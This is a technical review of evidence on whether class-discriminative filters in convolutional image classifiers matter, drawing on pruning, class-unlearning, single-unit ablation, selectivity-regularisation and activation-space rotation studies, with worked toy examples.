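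None of this shows that filters are interchangeable before retraining. The choice of filters mattered a lot in *Application and interpretation of deep learning for identifying pre-emergence magnetic-field patterns* (2020). The study trained a small network to recognise patterns on the Sun that precede the emergence of strong magnetic fields. It repeatedly halved the number of filters in the last convolutional layer, training the network further after each cut except the last, from eight filters to four. It measured success by the true skill statistic, which is the share of real cases the network recognises minus the share of negative cases it wrongly flags.

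With four filters left, the pruned network scored 82.5%, comparable to the original with 256. Networks that lost random filters at each step scored 34.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points. The last cut, from eight filters to four, may explain much of this gap. If a network relies on four particular filters out of eight, a random choice of four has only a 1 in 70 chance of including them all. Even with the study's own pruning algorithm, going down to two filters reduced the score to 68.9%, so by then the network was losing filters it needed.

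*PrivyNet* (2017), which proposes a framework for training networks while protecting private images, directly tested class separation as a pruning score. It measured how useful each channel was for classification, then checked whether the Fisher discriminant could identify the least useful ones. Pruning 64 channels by Fisher score removed 69.7% of the 32 least useful channels, compared with 50.3% for random pruning. But Fisher pruning kept the rest of those 32 while removing more useful channels. Class separation therefore predicts usefulness, but not well enough to show that every low-scoring filter is dispensable.

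The removability claim lacks a random control. Murti and Bhattacharyya could provide one by deleting the same number of randomly chosen filters from each layer, without fine-tuning, and repeating this many times. L1 pruning can't replace this control, because it may be worse than random. If DisCEdit-SP lost 1.91 points on VGG16 and random deletion lost 20, low-scoring filters would be unusually dispensable. If random deletion lost only 3, the small loss from DisCEdit-SP would mostly reflect the network having too many filters. The 2023 experiments with the LDIFF score did use random pruning, but to predict how well individual layers would tolerate it.

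### Filters that do the same work

A filter can also be removable because it duplicates another, which a score for one filter at a time can't detect.

Suppose a network classifies images into four equally common classes: cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Two identical filters fire for every cat and dog and never for ships or trucks. A third fires for cats and ships, but gives the wrong output for 10% of images. When any one class is compared with the rest, the first two filters have a TV of 0.67 and the third has a TV of 0.53. An algorithm that keeps the two highest-scoring filters will therefore keep the duplicates. The pruned network can separate animals from vehicles, but not cats from dogs or ships from trucks, so its accuracy is at most 50%. Keeping one duplicate and the third filter would allow an accuracy of 90%.

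In this example, the most dispensable filter is one of the two best at separating classes, and the filter with the lowest score is essential. The mistake gets worse as the layer keeps fewer filters. With room for three, the algorithm would keep them all and the problem would go unnoticed. This may be part of the reason why the losses in the VGG networks grow faster at higher sparsities, where a method that ranks filters separately no longer has room for duplicates.

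Levin and Singer's 2025 method tries to avoid this by choosing filters that complement each other. Layer by layer, it compares the filters' profiles of scores for all pairs of classes and selects filters from different regions of the space of profiles. In the example, the duplicates have the same profile, with a TV of 0 for cats against dogs and for ships against trucks, and 1 for the other four pairs. The third filter has a TV of 0.8 for four pairs, including the two that the duplicates do not separate, so choosing filters with different profiles leads to the better combination.

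Levin and Singer report that this approach makes networks substantially smaller without reducing accuracy. But their result doesn't isolate the benefit of complementary selection, because their method also differs from DisCEdit-SP in how it measures separation. A cleaner experiment would use one set of scores to choose filters in two ways, by rank and by complementary profiles, with the same number of filters per layer and no retraining. The difference in accuracy would measure how much redundancy matters.

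CHIP may perform almost as well as DisCEdit-SP because it also looks for redundancy, though without using class labels. Deleting one of the two duplicates would be justified, since their maps are identical. But similarity between outputs can also be misleading. In the noise example, s + n and n have a correlation of 0.95, so the noise filter looks like a near-copy of its partner, but the small difference between them contains all the network's information about the class. Levin and Singer's profiles would not prevent the noise filter's removal either, because it doesn't separate any pair of classes. Showing that the filter matters requires testing it together with its partner, for example by switching it off, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 63%.

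## Does removing a class's discriminative filters remove the class?

To test the importance claim, researchers have to delete the filters that separate classes best. Murti and Bhattacharyya did this one class at a time, as a form of class unlearning, which means changing a network so it stops recognising one class but still recognises the others. If a network relies on its cat-separating filters to recognise cats, deleting them should ruin its accuracy on cats. If those filters matter only for cats, accuracy on the other classes should stay the same.

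### Deleting the top scorers

Their unlearning algorithm, DisCEdit-U, works as follows:

1. Pick a class to forget, such as cats, and pass some images of cats and some of other things through the network.
2. Score each filter in the late layers by how well its output separates cats from all the other images together.
3. In each of these layers, set a preset number of the highest-scoring filters to zero.
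4. Measure accuracy on test images of cats, and separately on test images of the other classes.

Murti and Bhattacharyya edited only the last eight layers of VGG16 and the final block of layers in ResNet56. They also tested a small vision transformer, which has no filters, by pruning its fully connected layers. They repeated the experiment with each class as the one to forget and averaged the results over the classes.

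The cuts removed only 5.4% of VGG16's weights and 1.8% of the two ResNets' weights. For VGG16, that is roughly 100 to 200 of the 3,584 filters in the eight layers, assuming that the layers are convolutional, have the standard widths and each lost the same share. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Original | Forgotten class | Other classes | Forgotten class, fine-tuned | Other classes, fine-tuned |
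|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 94.16 | 8.7 | 82.5 | 3.7 | 91.6 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 94.37 | 16.3 | 85.9 | 9.7 | 89.4 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 9.4 | 83.9 | 6.0 | 86.6 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 88.2 | 16.5 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 71.2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 11.3 | 68.0 | 10.7 | 72.9 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 17.9 | 68.7 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 69.5 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 14.6 | 61.0 |

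These figures must be the accuracies that remained, although the paper's caption calls them accuracy drops. If they were drops, VGG16 would have lost 8.7 points on the class it was supposed to forget and 82.5 points on the other classes. Kashyap and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper, later ran DisCEdit-U on other networks and reported similar numbers as accuracies.

According to the paper's introduction, accuracy drops by 83% on the forgotten class and increases by 1.2% on the remaining classes, without any fine-tuning. The first figure is about right for the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, but the second doesn't match the table. Before fine-tuning, every network lost between 6 and 25 points of accuracy on the other classes. Even the fine-tuned networks all ended below their original accuracy.

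Removing a class could in principle slightly improve accuracy on the others, because a network that never answers "cat" can't mistake other images for cats. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), a five-layer network classified 89.6% of the remaining CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 90.7% after retraining from scratch without the forgotten class. The 1.2% figure might come from one favourable class or an earlier experiment, but the averages don't support it.

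### Could any filters have done this?

As with pruning, the obvious control is to delete the same number of filters at random, or the ones with the largest weights. Murti and Bhattacharyya report neither for DisCEdit-U, but their averages rule out general damage to the network as the explanation for the lost accuracy. Deletion at random or by weight size doesn't depend on which class is the target. Since every class is the target in turn, the average accuracy on the "forgotten" class would then equal the average on the "other" classes, apart from chance. For VGG16, the two figures differ by 74 points, so the scores do pick out filters that matter much more to the target class than to the rest.

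This is the best evidence so far for the importance claim, at least for the top-scoring filters as a group. It is weaker evidence for any single filter or for filters with middling scores.

The missing controls would still help in interpreting the losses on the other classes. If deleting as many random filters from the same layers also lowered VGG16's accuracy by about 12 points, the number of filters removed would explain the loss. If it lowered accuracy by only one point, that would suggest the other classes depend heavily on the cat filters.

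A tougher control would delete the filters that respond most strongly to the target class, whether or not they separate it from other classes. DisCEdit-U's score mixes strength and separation because it uses the exponential of a feature map's magnitude. For example, a filter with a magnitude of 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else would separate cats perfectly and score 0.35. A filter with a magnitude of 10 for 60% of cats and 0 for all other images would have a TV of only 0.6 but score 0.60, so the algorithm would delete it first. The unlearning results may therefore partly depend on how strongly the deleted filters responded.

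### Damage to the other classes

The drop in accuracy on other classes is large compared with the number of filters removed. VGG16's error rate on those classes rose from about 6% to 17.5%.

Shared filters are a likely cause of the damage to the remaining classes. A filter that responds to fur helps to separate cats from most other images, and deleting it would also make dogs harder to recognise. The filters that aeroplanes and ships share in VGG16 can't explain the damage, because they are in early layers that DisCEdit-U doesn't change. For shared filters to be the cause, classes would have to share late filters too. If they do, forgetting aeroplanes should reduce accuracy on ships more than on frogs. The published results can't be used to check this, because they average over all the remaining classes.

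The scoring rule may add to the problem because, like TV, it ignores the direction of a difference. The algorithm may therefore delete a filter that responds strongly to everything except cats, which would probably harm the other nine classes more than the cat class.

*Deep Unlearning*, another class-forgetting method, addresses the overlap directly. It uses each layer's activations to estimate one space for the class to forget and another for the classes to keep, then computes the information the two spaces share. A direction in such a space can combine parts of many filters, whereas an algorithm that can only delete whole filters also removes whatever those filters contribute to other classes.

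When there are more classes than filters, some classes have to share filters. Murti and Bhattacharyya report that DisCEdit-U became much less effective when the number of classes exceeded the width of the network, as with ResNet56 on CIFAR-100. The edited network still correctly classified 31.1% of the images it was supposed to forget, and its accuracy on the others fell by 12 points. VGG16, which has up to 512 filters per layer, did better on both measures on the same dataset.

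Width is a reasonable explanation, but the two networks differ in other ways. ResNet56's shortcut connections carry information around the deleted filters, which could also help the network keep recognizing a class. ResNet56 was already harder to edit than VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where it had plenty of filters for ten classes. A fair test of width would compare several ResNets of different widths with the same number of layers.

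### Forgotten classes can come back

The fine-tuned columns describe different, more heavily pruned networks, so they don't establish that one epoch of further training itself helps a network forget the target class and recover accuracy on the rest. For the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 results, Murti and Bhattacharyya removed 18.4% of VGG16's weights instead of 5.4%, and 22% of ResNet56's instead of 1.8%. They pruned more because fine-tuning on the remaining classes raised accuracy on the forgotten class unless they removed "dramatically more filters". They leave the explanation to future work.

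This is surprising at first, since the fine-tuning images show none of the forgotten class. A toy network shows how it can happen. Filters m and n both output 1 for cats and dogs and 0 for ships, while filter w outputs 1 for cats only. The class scores are

cat = m + n + w − 0.5

dog = m + n

ship = 1.6

With all three filters, the network is always right. For a cat, the scores are 2.5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1.6 for "ship". Suppose the pruning algorithm can delete one filter, and it misses w and deletes m. The scores for a cat become 1.5, 1 and 1.6, so the network predicts "ship". It also misclassifies dogs as ships.

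Fine-tuning on dogs and ships can fix the dogs by lowering the constant ship score from 1.6 to 0.8. Dogs then score 0.5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0.8 for ship, and the network still classifies ships correctly. But cats now score 1.5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0.8 for ship, so the network recognises them again even though fine-tuning included no cats. The edit had broken something the network needed to recognise both cats and dogs, so the repair for dogs also worked for cats.

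If a forgotten class returns this way, the network still contained information about it after pruning. Low accuracy on the forgotten class is therefore weak evidence that the deleted filters held all of that information. The class's return doesn't contradict the importance claim, because the original network did depend on m.

Longer fine-tuning should have the opposite effect. No image in the new training data is labeled "cat", so training keeps lowering the cat score until it is no longer the highest. Kashyap and colleagues saw forgotten accuracy fall during fine-tuning in a Swin-T, a vision transformer that they edited with a different method. It fell from 8.83% to 0.1% after three epochs on synthetic images of the other classes, and to zero after ten epochs on real training images.

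A network can have zero accuracy on a class without any change to its filters. One of the comparison methods in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* masks the class's score at the output, so the network never predicts that class. We therefore can't infer from zero accuracy which filters the network had been using for the class, or whether it still has them.

### An earlier case in federated learning

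Researchers tried deleting class-specific filters before the hypothesis had a name. In *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove a class from a network trained by federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network without sending their images to a central server. Removing a class by retraining is hard when the images aren't stored centrally, so they looked for filters to prune instead.

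They borrowed a score from document search, where a word is a good guide to a document's topic if it is common there and rare elsewhere. For a filter, the score multiplies two numbers. One is the filter's share of the layer's total average response to the class. The other is

log((1 + C) / (1 + k))

where C is the number of classes and k is the number for which the filter's response is at least the layer's average. With ten classes, this factor is 1.70 for a filter that reaches the average for only one class and 0 for a filter that reaches it for all ten. The score rewards strong responses, and unlike DisCEdit-U's, it doesn't select filters that respond to everything except the target.

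The CIFAR-10 experiments used a pruning rate of 5% for ResNets and 10% for VGG networks, with trucks as the class to forget. Accuracy on trucks fell from around 90% to 0% in all eight networks. But accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from about 84% to between 11% and 22%. In ResNet56 and VGG19 it was 11.11%, or one-ninth, which is what a network would get if it assigned every image to the same one of those nine classes. Such a network scores 0% on trucks because it no longer distinguishes between classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other classes fell to between 1% and 5%.

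Another of their experiments shows that the damage was not specific to the targeted class. They removed two classes from a ResNet20, one after the other, and measured accuracy after each step. Two of the runs started with aeroplanes, and the overall accuracy after that first step works out at 20.1% in both, so they probably describe the same network. In the run that removed aeroplanes and then dogs, accuracy on the two classes together was 0.25% after the first step. Accuracy on dogs was therefore at most 0.5%, down from about 78%, even though the algorithm had not yet pruned any filters to remove dogs. If a filter is needed for both dogs and aeroplanes, it is unlikely to be an aeroplane detector.

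Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks without the forgotten class. This restored accuracy on the other classes, while accuracy on trucks stayed at 0%. VGG16 reached 89.2% on the remaining classes, compared with 89.3% for a network retrained from scratch. The speed-up over retraining was about eightfold or more. An attack that tries to determine whether an image was in the training data succeeded about as often on these networks as on retrained ones.

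The method works well for forgetting a class, but it is much weaker evidence about filters than DisCEdit-U. The fine-tuning lasted far longer than one epoch, and training without trucks is enough by itself to make a network stop predicting "truck". Wang and colleagues interpret the fast recovery as a sign that they had cut the channels most relevant to the target class, but they compared their method only with retraining and another unlearning method. Networks with randomly pruned filters might have recovered just as fast.

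The difference in damage before fine-tuning may be due to the depth of the pruned layers. Wang and colleagues recorded responses in every layer and pruned several layers at once, while DisCEdit-U spares the early layers, whose filters detect patterns that most classes share.

### Forgetting a class without comparing classes

Kashyap and colleagues introduced the unlearning method ModHiFi-U in 2025. It finds the components that best reconstruct a layer's output and sets them to zero. It uses only images of the class to forget, so its score doesn't compare that class with others. Kashyap and colleagues also implemented DisCEdit-U on two of the same networks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies without fine-tuning, first for the forgotten class and then for the other classes.

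| Network | Original | DisCEdit-U | ModHiFi-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.99 | 3.2 / 91.6 | 0.2 / 92.98 |
| VGG19 | 93.50 | 2.39 / 84.2 | 0.86 / 77.85 |
| Swin-T | 92.31 | – | 8.83 / 73.57 |

On ResNet-50, ModHiFi-U almost completely erased the class and lowered accuracy on the other classes by only two points. It beat DisCEdit-U on both measures, although DisCEdit-U was designed to find filters that separate the class. On VGG19, ModHiFi-U removed slightly more of the class than DisCEdit-U but lowered accuracy on the other classes more. It did poorly on Swin-T, where accuracy on the other classes fell by almost 19 points.

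The methods differ in what they remove as well as in how they score filters. ModHiFi can remove single slices of a filter's weights, which is finer than deleting whole filters. On VGG19, however, Kashyap and colleagues removed whole channels, and they did so in twelve layers, while DisCEdit-U edited eight. Both choices could explain why accuracy on the other classes fell more there.

Even so, the ResNet-50 result is some evidence against a strong version of the importance claim. If components were important because they separate classes, a method that ignores separation should have made a less precise edit. The components that contribute most to a layer's output for cats may also separate cats best, so that both methods find roughly the same components. Or components may be important because they respond strongly to the class, with separation as a frequent side effect. Comparing the components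 that each method deletes from the same network would help to distinguish these explanations, as would deleting equal numbers of filters that are high on one score and low on the other.

Kashyap and colleagues included a random control when measuring overall accuracy, but not when measuring unlearning. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, removing about 22% of the high-fidelity components from a layer lowered accuracy by around 70%. Removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 32%, and removing low-fidelity components by about 1%. Random removal did nearly half as much harm as targeted removal, so an accuracy drop reported without a control can be misleading.

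A network can also forget a class without anyone choosing components. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the unwanted class, left the same ResNet-50 with 6.59% accuracy on that class and 93.44% on the others. (Murti and Bhattacharyya also cite COAR, an attribution method that others have used to make an ImageNet network forget one class.) *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* raises the general problem for language models, where researchers often edit a component, see the expected change in behaviour, and conclude that the behaviour is located there. The paper proposes judging a location by the best possible edit there, instead of whichever edit the researchers happened to try. For DisCEdit-U, the equivalent would be to look for the set of low-scoring filters whose removal most reduces accuracy on cats and least reduces it on everything else. If no such set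 came close to the 74-point gap in VGG16, the case for the high-scoring filters would be much stronger.

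## Do networks rely on their class-selective units?

In 2018, five years before the hypothesis was named, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind switched off the units of trained networks one at a time. (A unit is a convolutional filter with its feature map, or a single neuron in a fully connected layer.) They found that the most class-selective units mattered no more than the rest. Their paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, warned that explanations of networks based on highly selective units may be misleading. Their result is the main evidence against the claim that discriminative filters drive predictions. Later studies reached different conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

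### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues averaged each feature map over its positions, after the network had set negative values to zero, and compared the averages for different classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most strongly, and μ_rest is its average output for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's average output is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

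Because the index uses only averages, it can miss perfect class separation. Suppose a filter outputs 5 for every cat, and for every other class it outputs 0 on half the images and 10 on the other half. Every class averages 5, so the index is 0, even though the outputs for cats never overlap with the others and the TV distance is 1. The 2024 pruning score would detect this separation, because s² − 10s is −25 for every cat and 0 for everything else. The index can also greatly overstate separation. A filter that outputs 0 for every image except one cat in a hundred has a selectivity of 1 but a TV distance of only 0.01.

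The index also ranks filters differently from η, the error rate that Murti and Bhattacharyya use to define discriminative ability. The table shows the three earlier filters, which either fire or don't, in a network with ten equally common classes, and adds the mutual information between each filter's output and the class, in bits.

| The filter fires for | Class selectivity | η (lower is better) | Mutual information |
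|---|---|---|---|
| cats only | 1 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| cats and dogs | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| five of the ten classes | 0.38 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The cat filter ranks first by selectivity but last by η and mutual information. So a finding that highly selective units are unimportant applies mostly to filters like this one, not to filters that rank highly by η.

### One unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they set only that unit's output to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. They then compared each unit's selectivity with this increase in loss.

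In the digit network, the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective filters tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective filters did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues repeated all the experiments with mutual information in place of selectivity and got similar results. This is the more serious problem for the hypothesis, because mutual information is zero only if a unit's output has the same distribution for every class, so it detects the filter that outputs 5 for cats and 0 or 10 for everything else. Like η, it is also higher for filters that help with many classes. The objection that they used the wrong measure of separation therefore explains only part of their result.

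Another of their checks looks weaker today. They compared selectivity with the total size of a filter's weights, then a popular guide to which filters could be pruned, and found no correlation on ImageNet and a negative one on CIFAR-10. But in the 2024 pruning experiments, weight size was a much worse guide than class separation, so the lack of a positive correlation with weight size is only weak evidence against a selectivity score.

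Ablating single units also makes any relationship between class selectivity and importance hard to detect. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes in its review of this experiment that most units had little effect on accuracy when ablated. If nearly all the effects are close to zero, the ranking of units by importance depends mostly on tiny differences and will correlate weakly with almost anything. Duplicated filters add to the problem, because when one is ablated, another can still detect the same feature.

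Some evidence suggests that networks that generalise well are especially robust to ablation. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same design on CIFAR-10 and ablated growing numbers of randomly chosen filters. The five networks that generalised best to new images tolerated this better than the five that generalised worst. Ablating a single filter is therefore least likely to reveal anything in well-trained classifiers, which are the networks the hypothesis is about.

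### Overall accuracy and single classes

Overall accuracy can hide a network's dependence on a specialised filter. Suppose ablating an edge detector lowers accuracy on each of ten classes by 5 points, while ablating a cat filter lowers accuracy on cats by 30 points and doesn't affect the other classes. Overall accuracy falls by 5 points without the edge detector and by 3 points without the cat filter. The cat filter therefore seems less important, although the network relies on it heavily for cats. With 1,000 classes, ablating the cat filter would lower overall accuracy by only 0.03 points.

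Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) made this reply in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using experiments on AlexNet and ResNet18. They trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, then removed individual filters and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. One filter in the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

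For more than half of the fifth-layer filters, ablating that filter alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Even if an ablation only disturbed borderline images at random, the worst-hit of 365 classes would lose some accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. If removing a filter made a random 5% of each class's images wrong and another 5% right, the worst-hit class would lose about 6 or 7 points. A 10-point loss isn't far above that, so the count of "more than half" may include some noise. Losses of 23 and 50 points are too large to explain this way, and the classes that lost the most accuracy also matched what the filters visibly responded to.

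In the Places AlexNet, removing a more selective filter did less harm to overall accuracy, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but more harm to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a filter's worst-hit class from its selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on fifth-layer filters from three networks and tested it on two others, where it was correct for 38% of filters, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

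That is strong evidence that class preferences and class-specific damage are connected, though the classifier was still wrong about most filters. A bed filter may respond most strongly to bedrooms but matter most for recognising youth hostels, perhaps because the network has other ways to recognise a bedroom.

Averaging over classes can't fully explain the original study's results, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and a 30-point loss for one class would still lower overall accuracy by 3 points. Morcos and colleagues also used batch normalization, which rescales each filter's output during training, in their convolutional networks, while the AlexNet with the bed filter did not have it. When Zhou and colleagues added it to the AlexNet, the largest losses for single classes shrank. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, shrank them much more when applied to the fifth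 layer, but filters in the fourth layer then became more important to particular classes.

Morcos and colleagues had already found that batch normalization lowers the selectivity of filters while raising their mutual information with the class. Networks trained with it may therefore have fewer filters that serve one class and more that help with several. The ResNets in the pruning and unlearning experiments use batch normalization, so the bed filter is probably a more extreme case than most of their filters.

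### Depth and groups of filters

In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage came from early layers, and late layers showed no relationship. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) used another measure of importance and found that it was strongly related to selectivity in shallow layers, less so in deeper layers, and not at all in a network trained on ImageNet.

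The early-layer result is easy to reconcile with the hypothesis, or at least with a version restricted to late layers. Many classes share the early filters, and ablating these did the most damage in all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested. An early filter that prefers one class may just be a less useful edge detector. Consistent with this, *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that ablating filters with a strong preference for one edge orientation did more damage than ablating filters without one. Networks may depend on early filters that are selective for features rather than classes.

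The missing relationship in late layers is harder to dismiss, because DisCEdit-U deletes filters in those layers and class separation should matter most there. Differences in what the researchers deleted may explain it. DisCEdit-U removes the best-separating filters together, so it would remove both copies of a duplicated filter, and its results are broken down by class.

Experiments on groups of units suggest that networks do rely on their class-selective units. Amjad and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that a unit's selectivity does not predict the effect of ablating it alone, but when they ablated units cumulatively, selectivity seemed to help the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes this benefit as mild. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that redundancy may explain why the single-unit and cumulative results differ.

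To find the group of filters that matters most to each class, Zhou and colleagues removed the fifth-layer filter whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class, then the next most damaging one, and so on. Averaged over all 365 scene classes, removing five of the layer's 256 filters cut accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten cut it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random filters made almost no difference.

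This is the random control that DisCEdit-U lacks, and it shows that recognition of a class can depend on a small part of a layer. But the search chose filters by how much their removal reduced bedroom recognition, regardless of selectivity, so it could have picked a filter that responds equally to every class. Testing the importance claim would require repeating the experiment with the ten filters that best separate bedrooms from other scenes and comparing the resulting drop with the 40-point drop from the search.

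Removing filters can also hurt some classes more than others even when the filters weren't chosen to target those classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters in each layer of a VGG-19 and found that some layers mattered much more to particular classes than to the average class. A fair test of class-selective filters should therefore compare removing them with removing random filters from the same layer, measuring the effect on the same class.

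### Training a network without selective filters

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to use the missing unit. Leavitt and Morcos asked a different question, which is whether networks need to learn selective units at all. They added the average selectivity of all the filters to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. They trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and a ResNet20 and a VGG16-like network on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies of each network from different random starting points.

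| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 times | up 2 points |
| ResNet18 | 3 times | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 2.5 times | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 20 times | down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 5 times | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10 times | down about 1 point |

The ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% when its average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, so ordinary training had made it more selective than was best for accuracy. When selectivity was rewarded instead, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest reward tested, and dropped to about 25% at the largest.

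Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. That conclusion is sound, but it is weak evidence about which filters an ordinary network depends on, because training with the selectivity penalty produces a different network. An ordinary ResNet20 might rely entirely on its selective filters even though another ResNet20 can learn to perform well without them.

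The result bears more directly on the existence claim, which is supposed to hold for well-trained classifiers in general. A network with 2 points less accuracy and almost no selectivity would be a counterexample if its filters also had low TV distances. But the penalty applies to averages, so a network can satisfy it without losing separation. Suppose a filter outputs 1 for cats and 0 for other images, which gives it a selectivity of 1. If training adds 9 to all its outputs, they become 10 and 9, and the selectivity falls to 0.05. The TV distance is still 1, and the next layer can subtract the 9.

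Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had merely hidden the selectivity. They compared penalised and ordinary networks with a method that ignores shifts, rotations and other linear changes, and the networks still differed. They also searched for the weighted sum of filters with the highest possible selectivity, and this maximum fell as the penalty grew. So the penalty did more than shift or rotate the same outputs. But neither check measures how far the distributions for different classes overlap, so the penalised filters may still have been discriminative in the sense of the hypothesis. Scoring them with TV bounds would settle this with little effort.

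In the last two convolutional layers, the best weighted sums were about as selective with the penalty as without it. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes. So near the output, a network can have unselective filters even when weighted sums of those filters are highly selective.

Another way of encouraging specialised filters reduced accuracy much less than the reward did. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it only to the last convolutional layer. In some rounds of training, a learned gate let each filter's output through only for one or a few classes. The other rounds and the finished network used no gates. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 trained this way reached 91.92% accuracy, compared with 91.69% for ordinary training, and its filters carried more information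 about their best class. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.76% to 67.84%.

Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied their term to only the final three layers, so the choice of layers probably doesn't fully explain why their findings differ from those of Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues let similar classes share filters and gave some classes more filters than others, which may suit classification better. Either way, specialised filters didn't reduce accuracy with ten classes but did with a thousand. The two studies show that networks with very different amounts of specialisation can be about equally accurate, so the share of discriminative filters in a network partly depends on how it was trained.

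### Filters and directions

Since combinations of filters near the output are selective, single filters may be the wrong thing to score. Averaging each feature map turns an image into a list of numbers, one per filter. For a layer with 256 filters, this list is a point in a space with 256 axes, called activation space. Each filter is one axis, and a weighted sum of filters is a direction. In a distributed code, information about the class lies along directions that combine many filters, so each filter has only a small share of it.

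For example, let c be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let b be the image brightness, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. One filter outputs b + c and another outputs b − c. Each has a TV of only 0.26, because brightness varies much more than c does. But half the difference between the two outputs is c, so this direction separates cats from dogs perfectly.

Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives a new layer in which, apart from a change of scale, one filter outputs b and the other outputs c. Their TVs are 0 and 1, respectively. If the next layer's weights are rotated to match, the network's prediction for every image stays the same. The rotated layer fits the hypothesis perfectly, because the network needs only the discriminative filter and the other can be removed. The original layer differs only in its choice of axes, but both of its filters are moderately discriminative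 and the network needs both.

*Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether the axes of a real network are special. Its method compares the image regions where a unit responds most strongly with regions that people have labelled with a visual concept, such as a texture, an object or part of an object. If the two overlap enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. The study counted how many different concepts had a detector in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, then applied a random rotation to the layer's activation space and counted again.

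The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts, but rotation destroys no information. If the original network is g(f(x)) and Q is the rotation, a later layer can first undo it, giving g(QᵀQf(x)), which is the same function as g(f(x)).

This supports studying filters, because training had lined up recognisable concepts with individual units far more often than chance would. One likely reason is that networks set each unit's negative values to zero separately, which gives the axes a role that other directions don't have. But the test also shows that a layer can be equally useful for classification with far fewer recognisable detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, also found a large loss of recognisable detectors in a second network.

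A filter can detect a recognisable concept without separating classes, and neither test involved ablation. Zhou and colleagues tested importance more directly. They rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and a late layer of ResNet18, removed one random direction at a time, and compared the damage with that from removing one filter at a time. Removing a filter did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. This is good evidence that a late filter is a meaningful unit for explaining predictions about a particular class. However, random directions are a weak comparison, because a carefully chosen direction could still do better than any filter, as in the cat-and-dog example.

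### What the 2026 studies of neurons add

For several years, most interpretability researchers studied directions in activation space instead of single units, because many units seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard example was a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units uses the same units to represent unrelated concepts.

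In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find the original examples, retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

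This is the most relevant recent result because it concerns an image classifier. It also fits Murti and Bhattacharyya's finding that class-specific filters disappear when a dataset has many more classes than a layer has filters. If a narrow network has one neuron for all cars, that neuron can separate cars from dogs but not sports cars from taxis.

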